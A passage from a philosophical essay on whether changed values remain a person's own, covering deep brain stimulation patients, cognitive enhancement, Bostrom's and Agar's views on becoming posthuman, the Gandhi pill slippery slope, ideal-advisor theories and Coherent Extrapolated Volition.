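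Her doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. Meier and D'Sa find problems with all three. Her usual settings may change after the operation. Her latest answer may come from a state she has been in only briefly, and her earliest is the one she had least time to think about. Following her earliest answer would also require changing the law, under which a competent person can reverse a decision she made earlier while competent.

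A more thorough method is to have her respond in each state to the reasons she gave in the other. Her doctors would write down her reasons word for word, change the state of the device, wait for the effect and ask again before showing her what she had said. For a fair comparison, they would have to switch the device back and let her consider the second set of reasons as well. If she still gave two different answers, she would have no neutral position from which to choose, because she is always either under stimulation or not.

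Her doctors might also change the options until she chooses the same one in both states. For example, more help at home might make the bigger operation acceptable to her even when her mood is low. Getting the same choice in both states would be the best outcome, but it will often be impossible. Meier and D'Sa also warn that doctors could narrow the options so much that she would have little left to decide.

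Switching off the device does not always restore the judgment that the doctors want to consult. The effects of stimulation usually fade within a few hours, but *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* shows that they can last much longer. The supervisor's mania continued for weeks after the stimulation stopped, and even once he was calmer, he did not accept the main danger of the treatment he was deciding about.

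Symptoms that return when the device is off can also distort a decision. The Dutch patient may have overvalued movement because he could not move at the time, much as hungry people buy too much food. Meier and D'Sa consider the test less suitable for psychiatric patients, because switching off the device may cause them extreme distress or make them a danger to themselves. If stimulation had helped a woman with anorexia to value her health, switching it off might also bring back the state in which she values thinness above her life, and her answer in that state would not be more trustworthy just because the stimulation was off.

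Finally, switching off the current cannot recreate the person who existed before surgery. The electrodes leave scars, and Meier and D'Sa think that long stimulation could make some initially reversible effects permanent. The patient also remembers the intervening years. After three years with a stimulator, a man may have made new friends or lost his marriage, and he will take this into account whether the device is on or off. Switching it off can therefore show his doctors what he thinks without the current, but not what he would have thought if he had never had it.

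For the same reason, agreement between the two states is weaker evidence than Meier and D'Sa suggest. They see no need to investigate further if a patient gives the same answer in both. But if stimulation has lastingly changed how much he cares about danger, he may accept a risky treatment both times because of that change.

### What relatives know

Relatives often see what a patient misses. The supervisor's family, for example, raised the alarm about his mania. But his wife had earlier joined him in resisting any adjustment. His elevated mood had improved her life too, which may have made it harder for her to see it as a possible warning sign.

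How much weight to give relatives depends on what they are reporting. If a wife says that her husband has gambled every night this week, his bank statements can confirm it. If she says that he always put his family first, or that he is not himself, it is harder to separate the facts from her feelings about him.

It also matters which earlier version of the person the relative has in mind. Adrian's wife could say better than anyone how he differed from the man she had married, but she had almost certainly never known him without the disorder. The opinion of P17's therapist was valuable because the therapist had known her since she was 15 and did not have to live with her, but therapists mainly know people as patients.

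Hurley (2024), in *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, proposes that patients and caregivers each write down how they see the patient's identity and personality, including the patient's values, before surgery. If the caregiver later thinks the patient has changed, both can consult these descriptions instead of relying entirely on memories that the outcome may have coloured. The exercise might also show that they disagreed from the start. If a husband lists his wife's patience and she writes that she is tired of being patient, he should be less quick to blame the stimulator if she becomes less patient after surgery.

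Hurley intends the exercise to help patients make better-informed decisions, not to let caregivers decide for them. When a patient is competent, informing the decision is the right role for relatives. Meier and D'Sa add that doctors need a competent patient's consent even to involve relatives. Pugh warns that if other people have much say over what someone's true values are, that person's decision may count as autonomous only when those people approve of it. In the invented story of Ms. L., the family may be right that she has changed, and her doctors should look into it. But if she is competent, her family's discomfort does not entitle them to have her stimulator removed.

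If a patient is not competent and the doctors cannot restore his judgment, they have to rely more on relatives to learn what he would have wanted. The doctors should then ask several people, including some who have little to gain from the answer.

### Deciding by competence and well-being

It is hard to say which self is the real one, so doctors might do better to avoid the question, as Synofzik and Schlaepfer recommend. Doctors would ask whether the patient can make the decision and whether the treatment does more good than harm, without needing to ask whether the patient is still the same person or has become more authentic.

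This approach works well in many cases. The supervisor's doctors did not need a theory of the self to treat a man who was threatening to kill his wife. P17 was distressed by her sexual desire and wanted help, which was reason enough for her therapist to adjust her device. The approach also protects patients who have changed a great deal and are doing well, because nobody can demand that they go back to their old selves.

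But it is less clear how to apply the approach when a patient's values may have changed. Pugh notes that people disagree about how much authenticity and estrangement matter to well-being. Suppose a man is cheerful and active under stimulation but feels that he is living someone else's life. If well-being consists only of pleasant experiences, he may be doing very well. His doctors were trying to avoid the question of whether his present values are his own, but they have to answer it if well-being includes living by one's own values.

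The legal test of competence covers whether patients can weigh information, but not whether the values they use to weigh it are their own. Some broader accounts of autonomy require that they are. Doctors who use the legal test may therefore miss a change in the values behind a decision, while those who use a broader account need a criterion for deciding whether the values are the patient's own. Pugh also doubts that doctors can always rely on existing accounts of autonomy to decide what to do when a patient wants one thing with stimulation on and another with it off.

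The woman with bowel cancer is in this position. She is competent in both states, and what is best for her depends partly on how she weighs a longer life against a hard recovery. Because her answer changes with her mood, her doctors have some reason to doubt that the answer she gives when her mood is low is her settled view. But she will probably have to recover with the stimulator on and her mood low, so they cannot dismiss what she says in that state as a side effect. If the operation can wait, they could offer to treat her mood or try other stimulator settings first, then ask her again.

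## Raising a healthy person's abilities, one step after another

Many patients can defend their new values as a return to who they were before they fell ill, but a healthy woman who gets an implant to improve her memory and reasoning can't. Her doctors can't treat every departure from her old values as damage either, because if her reasoning improves a great deal, she will probably change her mind about some things that matter to her and find that at least one of her old values rested on a mistake.

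The line between repair and augmentation is blurred. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* notes that vaccination could count as preventing disease or as improving the immune system, and that any cut-off for abnormal cognitive ability, such as two standard deviations below average, is arbitrary. For ownership, the distinction matters less than whether the person has an earlier healthy self to return to. Adrian hardly had one, although his treatment was plainly a repair.

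### New reasons and direct effects

Clara is a hypothetical 45-year-old accountant whose implant lets her keep more in mind at once. A year after getting it, two of her values seem to have changed. She has given up meat, because she can now follow arguments about farm animals that she used to lose track of, and her old replies to them no longer convince her. She has also stopped phoning her brother, who is often in trouble. She used to lie awake worrying about him, but now his problems hardly move her.

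Clara gave up meat because she saw new reasons to. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and writes online as tsvibt, has this kind of change in mind. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) writes that even values "depend on understanding", so more intelligent people may be able to improve them. Clara's indifference to her brother looks more like a direct effect of the implant, as if it had dulled a feeling on which her concern depended.

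The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* defines enhancement as an attempt to improve specific traits rather than whole persons. But a surgeon who aims at one trait may affect others, just as electrical current meant to treat a tremor can spread to brain circuits involved in emotion.

To tell the two changes apart, Clara could write down her reasons and show them to people without implants. If friends who eat meat find her argument hard to answer, it has some force independent of the implant's effect on her. She could also check whether each value responds to evidence. If she learned that a local farm treats its animals well, she might reasonably go back to eating its meat. But if nothing she could learn about her brother would make her care about him again, she probably didn't stop caring because of something she learned.

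Other people with the same implant would provide more evidence. If fifty recipients with very different outlooks all became indifferent to their relatives within a week, the implant would be the likely cause. Agreement alone wouldn't prove this, since fifty people who had just learned long division would also start to agree on many answers.

If Clara worried about her brother again within hours of switching off the implant, it had probably been suppressing her concern. But without it she might also lose track of the argument about farm animals and start to doubt her vegetarianism, even though the argument is still as good.

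All these tests are fallible, partly because a more intelligent person is also better at inventing reasons. Clara might argue persuasively that her brother has to learn to look after himself. tsvibt concedes that even very smart people can talk themselves into falsehoods. The order of events may help. If she stopped caring in the first week and thought of the argument in the third month, the argument didn't cause the change. It is harder to tell whether the implant has changed what she counts as a good reason, as stimulation did to the imaginary man who became ruthlessly ambitious.

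Values can also change because augmentation changes a person's circumstances. tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists, among possible dangers, the effect of knowing that one is augmented, which may change how people think of themselves and what they want to work on. Other people may also try to recruit or persecute them. Clara might lose touch with her friends just because she now finds their conversation slow, even though she has no new reason to think less of them and the implant didn't directly change her affection. Something similar happens to people who become rich or famous.

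### Which traits people would rather leave alone

People seem warier of pills for their feelings than of pills for memory or reasoning. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) studied how willing people were to enhance various traits. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants first rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to personal identity. The five they rated lowest were reflexes, rote memory, wakefulness, foreign language ability and mathematical ability. Concentration was seventh from the bottom and creativity eleventh. The five highest, in ascending order, were motivation, mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness.

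People were most reluctant to take pills that would enhance the traits they considered most fundamental, and they most often cited concerns about authenticity. Whether they thought an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. So their reluctance doesn't seem to have been mainly moral disapproval.

The ranking resembles the findings of Strohminger and Nichols, whose participants also considered moral traits the most central to identity. But it is flawed as a guide to protecting one's values because it doesn't account for how changing one trait can change another. Clara's implant improved abilities that people rank near the bottom, yet it changed how much she cared about her brother. Someone who accepts a pill for concentration and refuses one for empathy may still become more or less empathetic.

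The reluctance also depended on wording, even though wording could not make a pill any safer for people's values. When advertising taglines described the pill as enabling people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones.

### Losing touch with what one cares about

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that large enough gains in ability would cut people off from what they care about. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. The argument runs roughly as follows:

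- Premise 1: Many things matter to a woman partly because she has human abilities and limits.
- Premise 2: Radical enhancement would change her abilities so much that she would come to see many of these things differently, and would be right to do so given what she had become.
- Premise 3: She has reason to protect what she values now, even if her later self would not miss it.
- Conclusion: She has reason to refuse radical enhancement, even if her later self would be glad to have had it.

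Premise 2 is fairly convincing for some activities. An amateur runner admires a marathon champion because she knows from her own training how hard it is to run that fast. If she could run a marathon in five minutes, she would have little reason to be impressed. The premise is less convincing for attachments to people. A chess grandmaster can beat his young daughter easily and still look forward to playing her every Sunday.

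Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, is more hopeful. Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone with at least one central capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. These capacities are healthy lifespan, cognition, and emotion. Bostrom argues that for most people, some ways of becoming posthuman could be good, and that the case for preserving identity is probably strongest if:

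- (a) the changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing existing ones;
- (b) they happen gradually over a long period;
- (c) the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- (d) the new capacities still allow the person to use the old ones from time to time;
- (e) the person keeps old memories and many basic desires and dispositions;
- (f) the person keeps many old relationships and social connections;
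- (g) the transformation fits the person's life story and self-conception.

These conditions combine several of the criteria for ownership. Condition (c) requires endorsement, (e) mostly concerns connectedness, and (g) concerns narrative. Bostrom doesn't think a change has to meet all the conditions, and argues that we shouldn't judge technological changes by a stricter standard than we apply to migration, a new career or religious conversion.

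Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Any standard of identity loose enough to count an infant and the later adult as the same person would probably allow a comparable change in adulthood. A stricter standard would imply that growing up disrupts identity, but nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to large changes as such, but the comparison is weaker for values. An infant has no considered values to lose, whereas a woman of 45 may have spent twenty years building a life around hers. Bostrom discusses people whose existing commitments give them a reason to refuse. Mr. Bloggs, for example, is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her central preferences, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom considers him a special case, because most people could still keep their commitments after the change,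 often more reliably than before. This shows that they would be able to keep their commitments, but Agar worries that they might no longer want to.

Bostrom's description of the early stages illustrates the worry. The person who is becoming posthuman feels a deeper affection for loved ones, writes a novel and campaigns for political prisoners. But new friends, who talk about more significant things, have replaced the old friends who talked about football in the pub. Much of this may be a change for the better, but condition (f) is already somewhat harder to satisfy, even though the person's abilities are still within the normal human range. By the 170th birthday in Bostrom's story, the person has thoughts that unaugmented people couldn't understand.

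*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a different problem for people who want to become posthuman. They usually assume that their own survival matters, but they defend the possibility of surviving the change by saying that a person is just a pattern of psychological or physical features. Parfit argued that on such a view, survival isn't what matters. The dilemma is most serious for someone who plans to copy her mind onto a computer. Clara doesn't need the pattern view to expect to survive her operation, because she will wake up with the same living brain and a small device in it.

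The philosopher David DeGrazia defends people who want to change themselves. *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) discusses Marina, a hypothetical woman who isn't ill but wants to take Prozac to become more confident and outgoing. He argues that her new personality can be authentic if the project is her own and grows out of her own values, even though a drug produces the change. He later argued in *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005) that no core trait, such as personality or general intelligence, is inviolable.

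This seems right about Marina, who knows what she wants to become and can compare the result with her plan. It fits Clara less well. She chose to reason better, so she can claim her new ability as her own creation, and perhaps what she learned by using it. But caring less about her brother was a side effect she never set out to produce, and choosing a project doesn't make its side effects part of a person's values.

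### Eighteen acceptable steps

A person might avoid radical enhancement by taking only small steps and considering each one carefully. Scott Alexander's story about Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) shows how this can go wrong. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But if the pill made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, he would take it, because he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the million dollars to charity.

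He can then take the same pill again for another million. After careful thought, the original Gandhi might decide to stop after five pills, at 95% of his original pacifism. But the 95% Gandhi makes the decision about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and wouldn't mind going down to 90%. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous but no more, Gandhi will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

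Gandhi meets several of Bostrom's conditions, since the change is gradual, he chooses each step freely, and he keeps his memories. Condition (e) might stop him, because it requires him to keep many of his basic desires. But "many" is vague, and each new Gandhi would judge by his own standards whether he had kept enough.

A simple model shows how far small steps can take someone. It represents Clara's values as an arrow. When the arrow points north, she cares only about the people close to her, and when it points east, only about discovery. It starts out pointing north. Each upgrade turns it 5 degrees towards the east, and at every stage, Clara accepts any turn of less than 10 degrees from its current direction. The weight she gives to people is the cosine of the arrow's angle from north, and the weight she gives to discovery is the sine.

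| Upgrades | Angle from first Clara | Weight on people | Weight on discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5° | 0.996 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 18 | 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

After 18 upgrades, her values are at right angles to those she started with. If she has to choose between a sick friend and an experiment, she gives the friend no weight at all. Yet she accepted every upgrade, and each one turned her values by only half as much as she was willing to allow. The first upgrade seems to change almost nothing, because it reduces the weight she gives to people by less than half a percent.

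The result depends on all the turns going the same way. If people have many different values and each upgrade turned them in an unrelated direction, the turns would partly cancel out. The typical distance would then grow with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 5 × √18, or 21 degrees, after 18 upgrades. But there are reasons to expect the turns to line up. Every upgrade might have the same side effect, such as slightly dulling sympathy. Clara might also choose each upgrade to suit her latest values. If she had come to care more about discovery, for example, she would pick the upgrade that promised more of it.

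A large angle doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Clara could also end up far from where she started because 18 good arguments each gave her a reason to change her mind. The model measures only how far her values have moved, so we have to determine separately what moved them.

### Checks, limits, pauses and ways back

Comparing every step with the original Clara, instead of the most recent one, would stop the drift, but it would also stop most moral learning. With the same tolerance, she could have one upgrade but would have to refuse the second, which would bring her to 10 degrees from her original values. A woman of 45 whose values had to stay close to those she held at 15 would be badly off, even without an implant.

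A better version would count only the changes that the first Clara would reject after hearing the reasons for them. She can't hear them anymore, so someone would have to work out what a better-informed version of her would have said. It would help if, before the first operation, she had written down what she valued and why, as Hurley suggests for patients awaiting brain stimulation, and what would count as a good reason to change her mind.

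Alexander proposes a fixed limit. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but it works if he treats it as the only line he can credibly hold. The friend matters because the 95% Gandhi will want to move the line to 90%.

Such a limit is easier to defend than a directive to turn down the hospice volunteer's current, because Clara keeps everything she cares about after her fifth upgrade if she is refused a sixth. But by then she might have found a good reason to go further, one that the first Clara couldn't have foreseen. It might be best to let her ask for an exception, and leave the decision to people who haven't had the upgrades and don't profit from them.

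Pauses between upgrades would give her time to test her new values in ordinary life and give her friends time to notice changes. They would also make it easier to tell which upgrade caused which change. But a pause doesn't change the standard she uses to judge each step. If she waited a year after each step and then judged it by her latest values, her values would still be at right angles to her original ones after 18 years.

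Reversibility can be safer still if Clara's device is like a brain stimulator, but somebody has to want to undo the upgrade. Once she has lost interest in her brother, she may see no reason to get that interest back. The factory supervisor, who refused to come in for an adjustment, shows how this can happen.

A comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests a way around this for minds that run on computers. Before each change, the person would leave behind an earlier version with the power to examine the new one and roll it back. The commenter adds that this works much better if the new version is honest with its examiner. Some version would also need to be able to revise the arrangement, which could otherwise become an empty formality. The oldest version might therefore advise an intermediate one, which would understand the newest better and could still undo its changes.

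Millidge (2025) points out in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that nobody can save a copy of a living brain and restore it later. Removing Clara's implant, like switching off a stimulator, would not bring back the person from before the operation.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can guide their own values because they have some access to their own minds, and that this control should improve as they become more intelligent and better at introspection. That might be true of gradual changes that a person is watching for, but introspection may fail if an upgrade has also affected the person's judgment. The claim is also still a prediction, because there are no augmented people to test it on.

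### Augmented researchers and the safety of AI

Some people want to augment human intelligence in the hope that smarter researchers could solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably have the goals their makers intended. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that today's researchers are nowhere close to a solution, but that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own errors reliably enough to find one. The site adds that this would take years or decades, so governments would first have to stop the race to build superintelligent AI.

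The plan depends on the researchers' values as well as their intelligence. The site describes humans as "pre-aligned", because the smartest people share everyone else's basic social motives, and modestly augmented people would keep the same brain architecture and emotions. Augmented people might still try to seize power, but according to the site this should be manageable if they are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that people have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

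Choosing kind people makes sense for adults, but the method many supporters favour would create new people. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt estimates that editing genes in adult brain cells could raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at best, and therefore favours selecting or editing genes before birth. A child born this way has no earlier values to preserve, so the criteria for ownership can't be used to test whether the method preserves values. The child's values would depend on genes and upbringing, as other children's do, and nobody could check for altruism by interview before using the method.

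The overview treats the loss of human values as a much greater danger for another method, copying a brain into a computer and then improving the copy. The deeper parts of the brain are especially important for values and also harder to model, so the copy might think like a person but want different things. The overview also limits ability to seven standard deviations above average, roughly the level of one person in a trillion, because going further would add unnecessary risk. This limit would restrict changes in values only if they came mainly from the highest levels of intelligence.

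Millidge thinks the values of augmented people would be harder to secure than those of AI systems. Developers can retrain an AI system, monitor its reasoning, restore an earlier version and copy the version they like best, but they can't do any of this with people. Humans also have selfish drives, some are capable of elaborate deception, and power often corrupts them. Even if one augmented person turned out well, society would have to succeed again with each of the others.

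The two sides partly have different amounts of augmentation in mind. Millidge imagines millions of people many standard deviations above anyone alive, with everyone else coming to depend on them, while the book's website describes a much smaller step. For a few kind adults who become somewhat more intelligent, "pre-aligned" is a reasonable starting assumption. It becomes less reasonable with each further upgrade, because all human experience of human nature comes from people within the present range.

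tsvibt supports augmentation, but the second part of the essay lists reasons to worry about it, including some that tsvibt doesn't believe. One is that society may be less able to teach its values to people who are so unlike everyone else. Another is that raising IQ might make people more capable without making them wiser, which the essay compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

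The conference paper *"Superintelligence" as Caricature* (2026) argues that "intelligence" in this debate often means what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. More cleverness would help a kind researcher and a callous one equally.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made human self-enhancement one of its themes for 2026. It planned to give $2–4 million in that round, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026). The post is by tsvibt, one of the people recommending grants, who hopes to increase wisdom and deep empathy as well as IQ, but in practice IQ is the main goal because it is easier to measure and therefore easier to raise. If researchers measure only IQ after each upgrade, they could miss a steady change in what the augmented people care about.

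A limit of one or two steps might also be hard to keep. Suppose a group of augmented researchers has almost solved the alignment problem and believes that one more upgrade would be enough. They would have a far better reason to continue than the million dollars Gandhi was offered, and the people deciding whether to let them might not be able to follow their argument.

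## Asking an idealized model of a person what they would want

Instead of raising Clara's intelligence, someone could try to work out what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. The answer could be a friend's guess or, one day, the output of a detailed computer simulation of her. This would leave her brain unchanged, but the simulated Clara would change as it learned, and its advice might end up no more hers than a stranger's.

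### What a better-informed person would want

People already do this in small ways. Suppose Clara never got the implant, and she wants to give her brother cash for the deposit on a flat. She doesn't know that he has started gambling again. If she did, she would want to pay the landlord directly, and a friend who knows about the gambling can safely say so.

Several philosophers have proposed full-information theories, which generally hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Richard Brandt, for example, asked in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) which desires would survive if people repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind.

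The simplest approach is to ask what a fully informed version of the person would want, but this gives odd results. In a 2013 post, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed version would advise. On Railton's view, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. The philosopher Connie Rosati calls theories of this kind ideal-advisor theories.

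Part of the appeal of ideal-advisor theories is that they judge a life by the person's own standards. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. So if Clara's advisor no longer cares about anything she cares about, the theory loses much of its point.

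David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should idealize those desires. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. But if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there seems to be no independent standard for improved desires to meet. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like. Similarly, to find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester lets her rinse her mouth between flavours so that a lingering taste doesn't affect her judgment of the next one.

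This is a good reason to correct Clara's picture of her options, but a weaker reason to change the standards she judges them by. Rinsing her mouth helps her find out what she likes, while a different tongue would only show what somebody with that tongue likes. Much of the dispute about ideal advisors is over whether anyone could become fully informed without also changing the standards they judge by.

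### Whether one mind can judge every life

To compare all the lives Clara could lead, her advisor would have to know what each of them is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser explain, one part of the argument is about experience:

- Premise 1: Some lives can be judged properly only by someone who has experienced them.
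- Premise 2: Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
- Premise 3: The advisor would therefore have to live the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end.
- Conclusion: The advisor would then judge each life from a viewpoint very different from the one it had while living it, and might judge badly.

The advisor might spend forty years as a nun and then forty years running a nightclub. When she recovers her memories of the convent, she also remembers the nightclub. The silence that once felt like peace may now seem dull, and it is hard to say which impression is accurate.

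Sobel adds that recovering so many lives at once might drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to stay sane doesn't help much, because any version of Clara similar enough to speak for her might go mad.

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, a commenter who is apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that living a life makes someone the best judge of it. He says he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. On this view, the lives Clara might lead should be judged by her present values, and so should the weight given to desires she would acquire along the way.

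That is clearly right about heroin, and it keeps the advisor similar to Clara. But it excludes some of what she could learn from experience. If she has never wanted children, her present values may lead her to undervalue parenthood in a way that only having a child would correct. Someone has to decide whether becoming a parent would inform her values or replace them, much as patients had to decide whether brain stimulation had revealed something about them or altered them.

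Another of Sobel's objections concerns time. Clara's outlook changes as she ages, so she has a series of fully informed counterparts who may disagree with each other. Choosing the advisor based on Clara at 45 over the one based on Clara at 60 seems arbitrary.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer with a "parliament", an idea from Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Clara, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade to decide what to recommend. No version would need to live every life, so none would have to forget lives and later remember them. But no member could compare all the lives, and if most of the paths led to madness, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly mad. They consider this less serious if the parliament only has to help estimate what Clara values, because an estimate can be useful without being perfect.

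Sobel's last objection is that an advisor used to a near-perfect existence might think Clara would be better off dead, much as people might think they would be better off dead after severe brain damage. The comment attributed to Yudkowsky suggests that the advisor may be judging Clara's ordinary life as an enormous loss, since people typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. An advisor without this bias could see that small improvements would make Clara very happy. Another commenter argues that the obvious advice would be to raise Clara to the advisor's level instead of letting her die. But if she took that advice, she would face all the risks of augmentation that asking a model was meant to avoid.

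### An advisor with different feelings

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes the objection most directly relevant to continuity. Norlin's (1995) review of the article describes a person who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her idealized advisor needs empathy to understand fully how this hurts them. If she has no empathy herself, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, a woman who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her would love it.

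Janet, in the Dutch interviews, was in a similar position. Stimulation had made her less interested in other people, so an advisor who fully understood how her friends felt would need a capacity she had partly lost. The advisor might tell her to start caring about them again, and she could reply that this advice suits the person she was before stimulation.

But Janet also disliked being less interested in others, which gave her a reason to listen. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of what motivates them, so a full-information theory can take those ideals into account even when they conflict with other desires. This reply works for Janet because she still had the ideal, but it would not work for someone who was equally indifferent and content to be so.

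Rosati also doubts that the advisor is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, it would have to change its personality, and it might then have no personality of its own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this objection doesn't affect milder theories, which could define full information as everything the person is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know.

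This limit would keep the advisor recognizable, but it sometimes excludes what the person most needs. A man who can't tell when he is frightening his children has good reason to want advice from someone who can. Perhaps the advisor could have the ability he lacks, as long as it can explain its advice in terms of things he already cares about. If he wants his children to visit when they are grown, it can tell him that they won't if he keeps shouting.

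### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Ideal-advisor theories are accounts of what makes something good for a person. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is instead a practical proposal for what a very powerful AI should be built to do. The AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It should also take into account how people would develop together, and act only where their extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

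In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

A harder example involves Fred's plan to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred of Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. This extrapolation goes beyond correcting a factual mistake, because it gives Fred's beliefs and aspirations priority over his hatred. It resembles Frankfurt's account, in which people can disown some of their desires.

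Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and calls them provisional:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If some extrapolated versions of Fred want to live in Detroit and others in Salt Lake City, his volition about where to live has high spread.
- Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself. For example, Fred might not want a banana if he gets one, but complain if he doesn't.
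- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now, and how firm the steps were that led to it.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be unmarried if he married, and married if he didn't. More information about marriage might not help him, since he may already know that he would prefer the other option whichever he chose.

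Distance comes closest to a criterion of continuity. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Distance is measured from Fred's present self, so many small steps can still add up to a large distance. Clara could miss such a change because she compared each upgrade only with the last.

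The measure also has weaknesses. It depends partly on how good the explanation is, so a skilled speaker could make a foreign value sound familiar. It also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suggests that if people routinely modified themselves, we would regard Fred's rejection of the murder as a short-distance extrapolation instead of a medium one. But Fred would have to change just as much. In a society of heavily augmented people, very strange values might therefore count as close.

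Yudkowsky treats distance differently depending on who is extrapolating. Someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting each other's considered wishes and too eager to interfere. An AI could go further, but greater distance should weaken its power to promote things more than its power to prevent them. If Fred's distant future self valued cheesecake enormously for reasons he can't grasp, this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

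This asymmetry is sensible, but it can't depend only on whether the advice contains the word "don't". "Don't marry this man" leaves Clara with many other possible lives, while "don't see any of your friends again" takes away most of what she has. Yudkowsky's test handles both cases by considering how narrow a range of futures the advice rules out or aims for.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation by Yudkowsky, names three main ways to extrapolate a person: giving them more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and more self-knowledge, perhaps with more self-control. It warns that the last raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Arbital also describes the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very advanced AI, and as suited to a later system built by people already confident that they can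 align an AI with complicated goals.

### Different ways of reflecting, different answers

An idealized model of a person given "more knowledge" and "more arguments" could end up with different values depending on the order in which it received them. Suppose two simulations of Clara both start from her mind at 45. One spends its first century in a debating society and comes to see special concern for one's family as a bias. The other spends that century nursing simulated patients and comes to see the same concern as the source of all kindness. They then swap places, and eventually both have heard every argument and learned every fact. They may still disagree, because what each learned first affected how it understood what it learned later.

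If values are not facts that the simulations could discover, complete information doesn't show which simulation is right, or how to weigh a strong intuition against a simple principle when they conflict. Clara's wish to be consistent might lead one model to discard her love of her brother as an unjustified exception to a principle, while another keeps the love and gives up the principle.

Clara could choose the procedure herself. She might say that she trusts long conversations with kind people more than solitary study. Letting her choose ties the result to what she cares about now, but she may have no settled view about how to reflect, or several conflicting ones. She could also choose badly. A woman in a sect might choose a procedure in which nobody questions the sect's leader, and be satisfied with the result.

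Saying that she wouldn't choose that procedure if she were better informed raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide how to inform her before asking her which way of informing her is best. Requiring the finished model to approve of how it was made doesn't help either, because almost any model would, even a simulation that someone had brainwashed into worshipping the sect's leader.

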